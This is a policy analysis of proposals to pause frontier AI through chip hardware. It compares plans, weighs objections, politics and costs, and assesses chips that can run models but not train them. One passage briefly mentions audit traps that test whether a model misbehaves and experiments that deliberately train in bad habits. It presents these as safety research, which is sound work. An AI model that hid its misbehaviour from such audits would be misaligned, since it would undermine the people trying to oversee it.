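Plan S means shutting it all down. AI 2040 is sympathetic to the plan but does not recommend it, on the grounds that the agreement would be unstable and few governments would sign. This preference is not strong. In the discussion, an author from the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Soares thinks Plan S could succeed, and that the main value of attempting Plan A might be the alarming evidence it produced, which could persuade leaders to shut everything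 down.

In the scenario, Plan S is mainly a halt to AI development, and several readers wanted to add a ban on making AI chips. The ban would answer the authors' main objection, which is that if an agreement fails in a world full of AI chips, everyone can start racing to develop AI the next day. After decades without new chips, most of the old ones would have worn out.

But a complete halt makes any hidden project more important. Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 secret chips would fall further behind the legal developers every year and gain little. If everyone else had stopped, the same project would be the only one making progress, and after ten or fifteen years of improving its methods it could be far ahead. Hardware bans reduce the number of people who could try this but increase the reward for succeeding. The same is true of a hardwired pause, although its legal chips would let other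 countries run strong existing models in their own defence.

Supporters of a shutdown also have to say how they would use the time if AI can't help with the research. One participant in the discussion proposed raising human intelligence, arguing that people at their current level are like someone drunk or tired, who should not make an irreversible decision. Smarter people might solve alignment or find a way to do without superintelligence. The scenario author who replied thought it very unlikely that the whole population could be made smarter within 60 years, even if a ban on AI held for a century. A small group could be enhanced sooner, but they might just build superintelligence faster.

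### A moratorium on new chips

A call for a hardware moratorium, published in February 2026, was motivated by a different concern about open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models trail the best closed ones by between a few months and a year and a half. Even if a leading company made its own systems perfectly safe and kept every criminal from using them, within about a year anyone could download an equally capable model and strip out its safeguards. Rules for a few leading companies cannot prevent that, but a limit on the world's chip supply would also apply to the developers of open models.

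The proposal would end the production and sale of AI chips for data-centre training. Governments would enforce it through agreements with chip factories and export controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. An advanced factory costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build, so nobody could easily hide one. Existing chips would keep running existing services.

A ban on all advanced chips would be easier to inspect than a hardwired pause, since officials would not have to tell one kind of AI chip from another. It would also do more damage, because the same chips serve weather forecasting, medical imaging and other scientific work. The essay puts the total cost in the trillions of dollars and argues for acting soon because that cost rises each year as companies borrow more to build data centres. With no replacements on sale, the services people already use would slowly get worse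 as chips failed, and their providers would lobby for an exemption. Allowing inference-only chips would remove that pressure, because providers could replace the chips that failed.

A moratorium also would not affect chips that already exist, so by itself it would limit the next generation of training runs but not prevent another run of the present size. The essay acknowledges this, but argues that a halt would still stop the stock of chips from growing and give inspectors a starting point. It only sketches the conditions for restarting production, though it proposes restoring supply gradually to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities.

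### Taking the supply chain apart

Before proposing the hardwired pause, Krueger wanted to go further and remove existing chips too. Krueger's April 2026 essay, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, responded to a documentary that presented two futures. In one, governments lock AI down and spy on everybody. In the other, they let it spread, and terrorists use it to make biological weapons. Krueger proposed a third option, getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, so that there would be much less to spy on.

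The best part of the essay is its argument about surveillance. If dangerous AI gets cheaper to build each year, a government that controls how people use computers has to watch more people each year, and may end up watching everyone. If AI causes a sudden disaster, governments might panic and bomb one another's data centres. Removing the hardware early, while it sits in a few large buildings with enormous power supplies, could avoid both the surveillance and the bombing.

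Krueger would have governments buy out the companies and pay people to hand over chips that inspectors missed, perhaps at well above the market price. Closures could extend beyond TSMC and ASML to Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's lenses, and to the mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which the essay describes as the source of most high-quality silicon. Officials might also have to surveil a small group, the industry's engineers, to stop them from starting again in secret.

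Ending AI chip production could also disrupt phone production, because TSMC makes processors for both. Krueger gave this too little weight in arguing that consumers would mainly lose AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone, since phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. A reader of the essay asked whether Krueger meant to shut TSMC entirely, and how anyone would go on making phones if the mines closed. Governments could instead close only the steps specific to AI chips, such as high-bandwidth memory, but then the most difficult part of the supply chain would survive.

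Dismantling would still make a restart slower than it would be under any other design, because a country would have to recover lost skills as well as rebuild machines. Krueger's later proposal gives up some of that delay to keep AI services and most of the industry's business. The April essay warned that dismantling becomes less effective each year it is delayed, as chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread.

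### Fewer chips, with research left free

A milder proposal came from someone who had worked on AI 2040 for many months and was on the staff of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. They preferred either a shutdown of more than 25 years or what they called "Plan A*". Plan A* keeps much of Plan A but drops the attempt to hold back better algorithms, and it heavily restricts the supply of computing instead of building huge numbers of data centres. They thought it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own "in many world[s]". Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion ranked it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

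The 15-year delay is an informed guess, and participants in the discussion gave no calculation for it. It is plausible only if scarce chips also slow the discovery of better algorithms. One participant thought they would, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Others expected small groups to find far more efficient methods on modest hardware, in which case the delay could be much shorter.

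A hardwired pause would get part of the same benefit, because researchers would gradually lose the chips they use to test new training methods. But it would allow unlimited inference chips, which Plan A* would not. This would be a disadvantage if running very large numbers of existing models sped up AI research.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What it bans | What stays legal | Assumed length | What inspectors must check |
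|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | Making training-capable chips; frontier training on old ones | Approved models on inference-only chips; phones and laptops | No end date | Chip designs and factory output; conversion or destruction of old chips; hidden stock |
| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Existing models; training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and up to 10<sup>24</sup> with approval | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Where all AI chips are and what they do; new chips; researchers' work |
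| Plan A | Training above a shared, rising ceiling; undeclared AI data centres | Supervised training, sale of the resulting models and growing chip production | About ten years, to 2040; longer if alignment remains unsolved | Chip sales, declared data centres and published research; hidden stock |
| Plan S | Further AI development | Depends on how far the shutdown goes | Decades | AI developers and data centres; chip factories too, if the ban covers hardware |
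| Hardware moratorium | Making and selling new AI chips for data-centre training | Existing chips and models | Until developers can show that resuming is safe | Advanced factories and lithography machines |
| Krueger's dismantling plan | AI chips and the factories that make them | Phones and laptops, possibly with older chips | No end date | Closed factories, leftover chips and former engineers |
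| Plan A* | Most growth in the supply of AI chips | Research on algorithms; AI on the limited supply | 15 to 30 years | Chip production and sales; data centres |

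## The case against a pause built into hardware

Most objections to a pause built into hardware apply to any long pause, and opponents were making them by 2023, when the usual proposal was a ban on large training runs. Building the limit into chips weakens some of these objections, because inspectors have less to watch when a chip cannot train, but it strengthens others, because governments could not quickly undo a pause that turned out to be a mistake.

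Many opponents doubt that superintelligence is near, and if they are right, almost any burden a pause imposes is too great. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces a comment in which he says he would side with the critics of AI 2040 if AI were certain to remain a normal technology, and would be closer to AI 2040's position if superintelligence were certain to arrive by 2030. Someone that uncertain has good reason to prefer a pause that is easy to lift.

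### Safety research needs models to study

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model, opponents argued that a pause would damage the alignment research it was meant to help. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time. They build it, see what goes wrong and fix it, and a pause would confine alignment researchers to models they could already control fairly well. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, these researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory, much of which proved irrelevant to later systems. Some of the most useful methods since then, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, came from work on real language models and also made those models more capable. If alignment and capabilities are so hard to separate, a ban on advancing capabilities may also stop progress on alignment.

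Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued similarly against AI 2040 that a pause at GPT-2 would have left the world far worse off. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agrees that an early pause slows safety research more than a late one, which is why Plan A lets training continue at first. Krueger cannot give the same answer, because the hardwired pause is supposed to begin immediately.

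A better defence is that researchers still have a lot to learn from the models of 2026. One reader of the reply to Krier listed several ways to audit a finished model, such as setting traps to see whether it misbehaves, attaching small detectors to its internal signals, and looking for unusual activity inside it. The reader guessed that more of today's techniques need only the weights than need the training data and code. Such work could continue on inference-only chips if researchers can read the values inside the model as it runs. A chip with the weights etched into it might not allow this unless the designer planned for it.

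Some safety experiments require training, such as deliberately giving a model a bad habit to test whether a safety method can remove it. A regulator could license that experiment in a week under a legal ban, but under a hardwired pause, governments would have to predict how many old chips such work would need, and do so before destroying the rest. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects that a nearly complete halt would slow some of the more promising safety research.

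The 2023 critics also worried that progress would jump when the pause ended. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help check new ones, and a sudden jump would take that help away. But this argument assumed that governments would not restrict hardware, because so many industries use graphics chips, and that computing power would build up unused during the pause. A pause built into hardware is meant to prevent that buildup, although the critics had a point that restricting hardware is politically hard.

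### A pause that nobody ends

Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA research did after 1974, but others become permanent. A halt to nuclear tests above ground began in 1958 and became a treaty in 1963. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that grew into a plan to close all its reactors.

An AI pause could easily go the same way if developers had to prove a new model safe before the pause could end. People worry most about models that might hide their aims even under close examination, so the proof could take decades or never come. One opponent estimated in 2023 that there was a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Meanwhile, people would go without whatever medicines and wealth the delayed systems might have produced.

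Supporters can reply that a fixed end date would be worse, because the pause would then expire whether or not anyone had solved alignment. International agreements also often fail early. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project gives its own deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. So under an ordinary agreement, the risk that a pause ends too soon is at least as serious as the risk that it never ends.

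A pause built into hardware is deliberately harder to reverse than one that exists only in law. A legislature can repeal a law in a few days, but it cannot turn millions of inference-only chips into training chips. If AI proved much less dangerous than the pause's supporters feared, the world would have to wait for new hardware even after everyone agreed the pause was pointless.

Smaller mistakes would also be hard to correct. Under the MIRI draft treaty, governments could change the FLOP thresholds by agreement. But if engineers found a way to train on an approved inference-only chip after factories had shipped ten million of them, governments would have to recall the chips or start monitoring them. Developers normally retrain a model that gives dangerous advice or has a security flaw. If an approved model's weights were etched into silicon, the developer could add filters around the model,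 but the flaw would remain until the owner replaced the chip.

Designers could avoid this last problem by letting an authority load corrected weights onto the chips. But the authority could then also load a more capable model, and a later government might order it to. Supporters have to choose how much of the pause's permanence to give up so that mistakes can be fixed, and Krueger's *Fortune* article does not settle this.

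### Enforcement and political power

Another argument from 2023 is that only something close to a world government could maintain a long pause. Countries have failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also become harder as computing became cheaper. One estimate of the human brain's computation suggests that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold above which the MIRI draft would ban training, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. Police might eventually have to watch anyone with a moderate budget, and police-state habits could continue after the pause ended.

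In an April essay, Krueger starts from the same fear but proposes removing the hardware early instead. This works if chips remain the main obstacle to building dangerous AI. If better methods removed that obstacle, governments would face pressure for surveillance even with a hardware ban in place.

Krier objects that AI 2040 warns about companies gaining too much power but hands that power to governments, which have caused more of history's horrors. Krier adds that its verification system would catch a country that broke the deal but would not stop a government from abusing its own controls. The AI Futures Project replies that a US president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls, and that public monitoring would let everyone see what the government sees. A reader found this unconvincing, because a president who uses those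 powers loses political support and a court may overrule them. This is a good point, because a power that is slow and risky to use is less dangerous than one built into everyday inspections.

Privacy is a particular concern when inspectors monitor data centres. One critic of the AI Futures Project points out that its plan would give governments physical access to nearly all inference in readable form, when businesses and politicians would be using AI for almost everything. Under the plan, some consumer services would keep no record of conversations, but a government could remove that protection and keep the access. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, and that the plan would still work if far more inference were private.

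An advantage of a hardwired pause is that inspectors could check the hardware without monitoring what users run on it, because the chips cannot train models. This would not apply to retrofitted sites.

Whoever controlled the list of approved models would have the power to decide which systems billions of people could consult about medicine, law or politics. Buterin notes that some ways of pausing AI concentrate power far more than others, and prefers a switch that stops everyone's computing to one that lets a few governments cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. By that standard, a hardwired pause would be fairly safe if it also applied to the governments that imposed it. But a government that kept training-capable chips for research or defence would be one of the few still able to build a better model.

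### Governments do not agree

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needed some regulation, but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

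In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI to developing countries that same weekend. Hsiao adds that even the executive who proposed the slowdown concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be unachievable. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes a divided Congress and expects neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation before a serious incident.

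If the companies could not persuade the president to slow down, Krueger's larger demand has little chance in the near term. Congress could pass a pause in 2027, but it would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and supporters are proposing a pause that would last much longer than one presidency.

Friedman's criticism would still apply under a different president. The United States and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should keep the lead, who may inspect military sites and who should benefit. AI 2040 makes its deal attractive to China by sharing research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but Washington would find those terms the hardest to accept. If the deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can show whether a country is complying with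 a deal, but they don't give either country a reason to agree to one.

Friedman also thinks the plan overestimates what an American president can do. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies much more easily but is badly suited to letting outsiders audit them. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would each demand something in return for cooperating.

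These problems affect every international pause, but a hardwired one would worsen the dispute over who leads. Plan A at least gives Chinese companies a route to the frontier. A hardwired pause would freeze the approved models at roughly their present level, with American companies ahead, and an indefinite pause might keep them there for decades. One commentator in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that preserved American superiority. Governments could reduce the problem by putting Chinese models on the approved list or by letting Chinese companies run the best American ones. Either way, the United States would give up part of its lead, as it would under Plan A.

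The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal once its leaders see how dangerous it is to fall behind. Its critics are less sure that China is falling behind. One of them puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China already leads in robots, batteries and electricity production. An author of the plan replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to sign. That is reasonable, but each country may want a deal only when it is behind, in which case the two would never want one at the same time.

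Supporters can also point out that politics changes quickly in an emergency. In January 2020, few people expected the US government to close much of the economy and send money to most households within months. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares today's situation with the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The reviewer thinks that plan was not hopelessly far from working, but finds it worrying that a real nuclear agreement took so long. Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%, though governments might ignore the agreement when the time came.

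Friedman would begin with narrow promises, limited inspections, crisis hotlines and concessions that either side could withdraw. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly recommends using existing talks with China to prepare verification measures. A hardwired pause fits this approach poorly because it is designed to be hard to withdraw from. That makes each side's promise more believable once it has converted its chips, but it also makes the first step much more frightening. Governments could begin with a few data centres on each side and convert more as trust grew, but most of the world's chips could still be used for training in the meantime.

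### Control over the hardware

Some people oppose chip controls on principle, because they believe that whoever buys a computer should decide what it does. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), Alexander, a psychiatrist, responds by comparing Plan A's rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most other people hardly notice. The controls cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country.

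The US government has already accepted some of this. Alexander says that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security under a program for selling certain chips to China. An outside laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller reports. Inspectors could use a similar test to check inference-only chips.

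The comparison with pharmacies works better for monitored data centres than for a hardwired pause. A pharmacy that satisfies its inspectors receives the same Xanax as before, whereas a hospital that bought an inference-only chip would get a product with fewer uses. Owners of existing training-capable chips would lose something they had paid for, and in the United States many would probably sue. Ramez Naam, a critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks even Plan A violates the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches.

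Hobbyists who read Alexander's essay worried about the effect on home computing. One had built a computer in 2016 from old server parts, which were much cheaper than new ones of equal power. A hardwired pause would cut off part of that supply, because owners would have to hand over old AI chips for destruction instead of selling them. Another reader predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, regulators would lower the limit, and the rules would eventually cover ordinary computers. Others answered that laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines and that regulators could leave a wide margin.

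A pause would not need to restrict ordinary computers at first, but supporters of an indefinite pause cannot promise that it never would. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that governments can control AI facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware, and Alexander reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. Plan A would consider limits only if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level. Alexander expects this in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, within the first decade of a pause that began in 2027.

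Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. Its opponents support a bill to keep exported chips where they are supposed to be, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids all three. An inference-only chip with a fixed physical limit would not need them either. Buyers would know what they were getting, and neither a hacker nor a government could change the limit remotely. Buyers would have much more reason to worry about a chip with a software lock and a remote key.

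### The economic cost

Technology companies borrow more each year to build data centres, so the cost of a halt, already in the trillions of dollars, is likely to keep rising, according to the call for a hardware moratorium. If a pause reduced demand for AI, the companies would still have to repay their loans, and their lenders and shareholders could share the losses.

A hardwired pause should waste less of this investment than a moratorium on new chips would. Data centres and power supplies can serve inference-only chips just as well, and frontier research probably used less than a fifth of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. But companies built so much partly because they expected better models to bring in more customers. Nobody knows how much of the spending today's models could support on their own.

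*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause, compared with 11% if governments did not regulate AI. Rates tend to rise when companies see many profitable investments and compete to borrow, so the gap is a rough sign of how much economic growth investors would expect to lose. The forecast is one person's judgement, and it assumes that robotics would continue to advance almost as fast during the pause. A commenter on the forecast added that money leaving AI would move to other industries, which would make up some of the loss.

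The losses could be much larger over several decades. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI that could replace human labour might make economies grow at least ten times as fast. In that comparison, a pause built into hardware would let people install any number of 1880 lamps and generators but never invent better ones. Existing AI models can do much useful work, so the economy would keep benefiting for years as businesses learned to use them. Supporters of a pause accept the remaining loss because they think the next models could kill everyone, a danger that electricity never posed.

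Replacing the chips would add a cost that other pauses avoid. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 for an H100, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would be worth $1.5 trillion. Replacing it should cost less than that, since newer chips provide more computing for the money and owners would have replaced many of the old ones anyway. But if governments later decided the pause had been a mistake, anyone who wanted to train models would have to buy new hardware again.

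## Can a chip run a model but not train one?

Pausing frontier AI through chip production requires chips that can run today's models but cannot help anyone train a better one. The start-up Taalas has come close by fixing one model's weights in the circuit. Programmable chips are harder to restrict because training and inference consist largely of the same calculations. Designers can make frontier training on them so slow that few would attempt it, but they probably cannot make it impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys controls of this kind and calls them "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

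### Where training and inference differ

Training a model and running one require similar arithmetic. To process one token (a word or part of a word) during inference, a chip performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter, or weight, that the model uses. Training repeats this work and then goes backwards through the model, using about two more operations per parameter to pass the error from layer to layer and another two to calculate how each weight should change. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, so any company with enough chips to serve millions of users also has chips that can do enough arithmetic for a large training run.

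The difference in memory is larger. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the weight, two hold its gradient (how much the weight should change, and in which direction), four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold two running averages that smooth the changes. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes about 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H100s. Running the same model with 8-bit weights takes about one terabyte, or 13 H100s. But Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* also considers a training method that needs only 8 bytes per parameter, which would halve the gap.

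The two jobs also strain different parts of the chip. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model answers. During training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so the limit is usually how fast it can do arithmetic.

Training and inference differ most in how much data the chips exchange. A frontier training run uses many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips and learning from different text. After every step, the groups have to average their gradients, or the copies would diverge. MIRI calculates this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes, and every group must send and receive that much at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic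 is about 260 gigabytes per second.

During inference, the copies of the model don't need to communicate with each other. A group of 72 chips receives questions and sends out answers as text, which takes very little data. Even if each chip handled 10,000 tokens per second, the group would need only about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic. Within the group, however, the chips need fast links for both training and inference, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. A limit on communication therefore has to apply between groups.

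### Chips sold for inference can usually train

Many companies sell chips for inference, which normally means that the chips are good at inference, whether or not they can also train models. For example, Nvidia weakened the H20 for Chinese buyers by cutting its 16-bit arithmetic to 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. But the H20 has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second against 3.35).

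The cut therefore hurts training much more than text generation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a later version of the H100. Yet Phenomenal World (2025) describes the H20 as extremely valuable because of its edge in inference.

The H20 can still train models. It runs the same software as the H100, and Nvidia left the H20's links to other chips at the full 900 gigabytes per second. Repeating the Grok 4 run in three months would take about 1.1 million H20s instead of 160,000 H100s. That is a serious handicap for a company that can buy only a few chips. But it is a weak basis for a ten-year pause, because the world's output of AI computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and two years of that growth would nearly make up the difference.

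Slower links did not stop training either. Under an earlier version of the US export rules, Nvidia sold the H800 in China with links of 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter model it built R1 on. Its engineers had to work around the slower links. But 400 gigabytes per second is hundreds of thousands of times what inference needs between groups of chips, and a limit meant to prevent training would have to be far stricter.

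Inference chips had not become less able to train models by 2026. Google introduced Ironwood as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, but Turing Post, an AI newsletter, points out that Google's documentation also describes large-scale training on as many as 9,216 linked chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October that Amazon's Trainium, which had looked best suited to inference, is now good for training too.

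OpenAI's Jalapeño chip beats Nvidia's Blackwell chips on inference per watt in almost all the cases SemiAnalysis tested. OpenAI also used its own coding tool to adapt the video game Doom, and ran it on the chip. This shows that the chip can run programs its designers never planned for, though it doesn't prove that the chip can train a model. Inspectors would have to assume that somebody could write training software for it.

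Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is more specialised, but Nvidia sells it to work alongside its Rubin chips, which can train models. Nvidia says the combination delivers up to 35 times as much inference per megawatt. A hardwired pause would allow the LPX but not Rubin, so some of the gains advertised for inference hardware would disappear unless chip makers found a legal replacement for Rubin.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that some older inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be used for training without much effort. It rates making true inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, provided that designers deliberately make them bad at training. Some existing chips may already be bad enough at training because they can only perform operations in a rigid order. The paper also warns that anyone who wanted to train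 on such chips would put substantial effort into overcoming their limits.

### Less memory and coarser arithmetic

A designer could store a model's weights in read-only memory and give the chip very little writable memory, leaving no room for the gradients and running averages that training needs. But inference also needs writable memory, to store data about each user's conversation (the KV cache). Lucid Computing estimates that one of today's largest models, with perhaps 6 trillion parameters, would take up 6 terabytes of the memory in a 72-chip Nvidia rack and leave about 7 terabytes for conversations and intermediate results. The designer would also have to remove most of an inference chip's writable memory before training became difficult, and users would then lose long conversations or wait longer for answers.

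Chips with little memory can also combine it if they can communicate freely. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory on it, about half as much as an H100. That memory is extremely fast, which attracts customers who pay more for quick answers, according to SemiAnalysis. But people also use Cerebras machines for training, so a memory limit would need to come with a limit on connections. The memory limit would also apply only to new chips, because TSMC attaches the memory to the processor during packaging and nobody can easily remove it afterward. No company sells a programmable chip with its memory reduced to prevent training.

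Another option is to build chips that support only low-precision arithmetic, such as 4-bit numbers, which can take just 16 different values. Inference often works well at this precision. Training adds a very large number of tiny corrections to each weight, and rounding to 4 bits would erase most of them. Low precision also causes some loss of output quality, depending on the number format and how carefully the developer converts the model. The model on Taalas's first chip, which used a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, gave somewhat worse answers than the same model on ordinary chips.

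Engineers could not remove the high-precision circuits from existing chips, but a change to the firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) might disable them. Nvidia's experience with a similar lock is discouraging. In 2021 it sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card model, and in 2022 miners got software that unlocked most of the others. A government that wanted to train a frontier model would have far more to gain than those miners, who could earn a few dollars a day from each card.

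### Limits on connections

Capping the traffic between groups of chips targets the largest difference between training and inference, and it is the most practical option for existing hardware. MIRI tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. When the servers jointly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, they exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text inference needed about 10 kilobytes per second. Video generation also needed little traffic, but image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, close to the proposed limit of one megabyte per second.

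The test cluster handled only one image request every two seconds. A commercial service would be much busier, so its limit would have to grow with the number of chips. Lucid Computing, which develops systems of this kind, suggests a limit of 125 megabytes per second for a rack of 72 chips and says this would be at least twice what the heaviest normal use requires. That is about 1.7 megabytes per second for each chip, compared with 0.5 in MIRI's test. The two limits come from separate approaches but are fairly similar, and both are thousands of times lower than the traffic of ordinary training.

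Lucid would add a router that sends each user's request to a random group of chips, so that groups could not use requests to pass data to one another. It estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. A run that normally needs 100,000 chips, for example, would need 35 million. However, Lucid produced the estimate with Anthropic's Claude, and engineers have not yet built the system or tried to break it. The extra chips or time required would also shrink in proportion if inspectors allowed more traffic.

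Much of this penalty comes from the size of the forbidden model. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters would require 480 to 960 terabytes of memory, or 36 to 71 racks, so the work would have to spread across many groups that can hardly communicate. A model with one trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes with the standard method and 8 with the leaner one. A rack holds 13.5 terabytes, so someone using the leaner method could train this model inside a single rack without sending any gradients past the limit.

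At 40% of peak speed, one such rack would need more than a century to repeat the Grok 4 training run. But it could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in three to six months. A cap on connections would therefore enforce a pause on frontier training much better than it would enforce the treaty's stricter rule. Smaller groups of connected chips would be safer, but they might be too small to run the largest approved models.

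The cap would have little effect on inference in normal use. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to approve each load or allow occasional bursts. Lucid's version would be more disruptive. A model's web searches and any code it runs would have to go through machines outside the rack. Because each request might reach a different group of chips, the chips would also have to reprocess the whole conversation every time the user sent a message.

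One engineer could install a software version in about two weeks, according to MIRI, but the owner could easily fake the readings. A serious system would need sealed network equipment that the owner cannot alter. Engineers have built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors, and Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to make its models' weights harder to steal. That is a good sign for the basic technology, although Anthropic has no reason to cheat when it is protecting its own secrets.

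No one has yet shown a complete system at the scale of a real data centre. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* asks the US government to develop an inference-only retrofit package. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for a first demonstration of such a retrofit and lists unsolved problems with the optical parts that would let inspectors copy data-centre traffic.

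### Lists of permitted connections

Chips could also check which other chips they are connected to. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this idea, based on a 2024 workshop. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. If a chip detects new firmware or an extra chip in the group, it stops working. With an "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. A regulator sets how many other chips each chip may exchange data with and can change this limit later.

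Inference would lose little speed if the fixed group of chips were large enough for the model. In an ordinary market, buyers would dislike a fixed group because next year's models might not fit. A pause removes that problem because the approved models would stay about the same size. Repairs are a bigger problem, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the group needs a secure way to admit a replacement without admitting an unauthorized chip.

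The adjustable version would be more convenient, but it would make the pause easier to reverse, because a regulator could raise the cap by sending a message. It would also give attackers more to target. O'Gara and colleagues worry that compromising a few devices might be enough to connect groups that should be separate, whereas some other controls would force an attacker to break every chip.

Locking chips into small fixed groups is mainly an option for future chips. The H100 has circuits to encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, but it would probably need more of them to protect its fast links to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues list basic questions that researchers had not answered, including how large a group should be and whether anyone could verify a fixed group remotely. In existing data centres, technicians could get part of the effect by rewiring the racks into small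 groups and sealing them.

### Licences and off-switches

A chip could also be designed to stop working without regular permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each processor. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of that allowance, and when it reaches zero, the circuit blocks a small part of the chip that all calculations depend on.

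The scheme makes large-scale theft difficult because an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the processor around them. Petrie aims to defeat a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A government with its own chip experts and unlimited access to the hardware would be harder to stop. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Inference would run at nearly full speed.

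But the circuits count operations and cannot distinguish training from inference. The authority would need other evidence, such as inspections or traffic records, before issuing a licence. This makes an off-switch useful mainly as a backup. If a government expelled the inspectors, its chips would stop working within days. Without the off-switch, the government could use them for training immediately.

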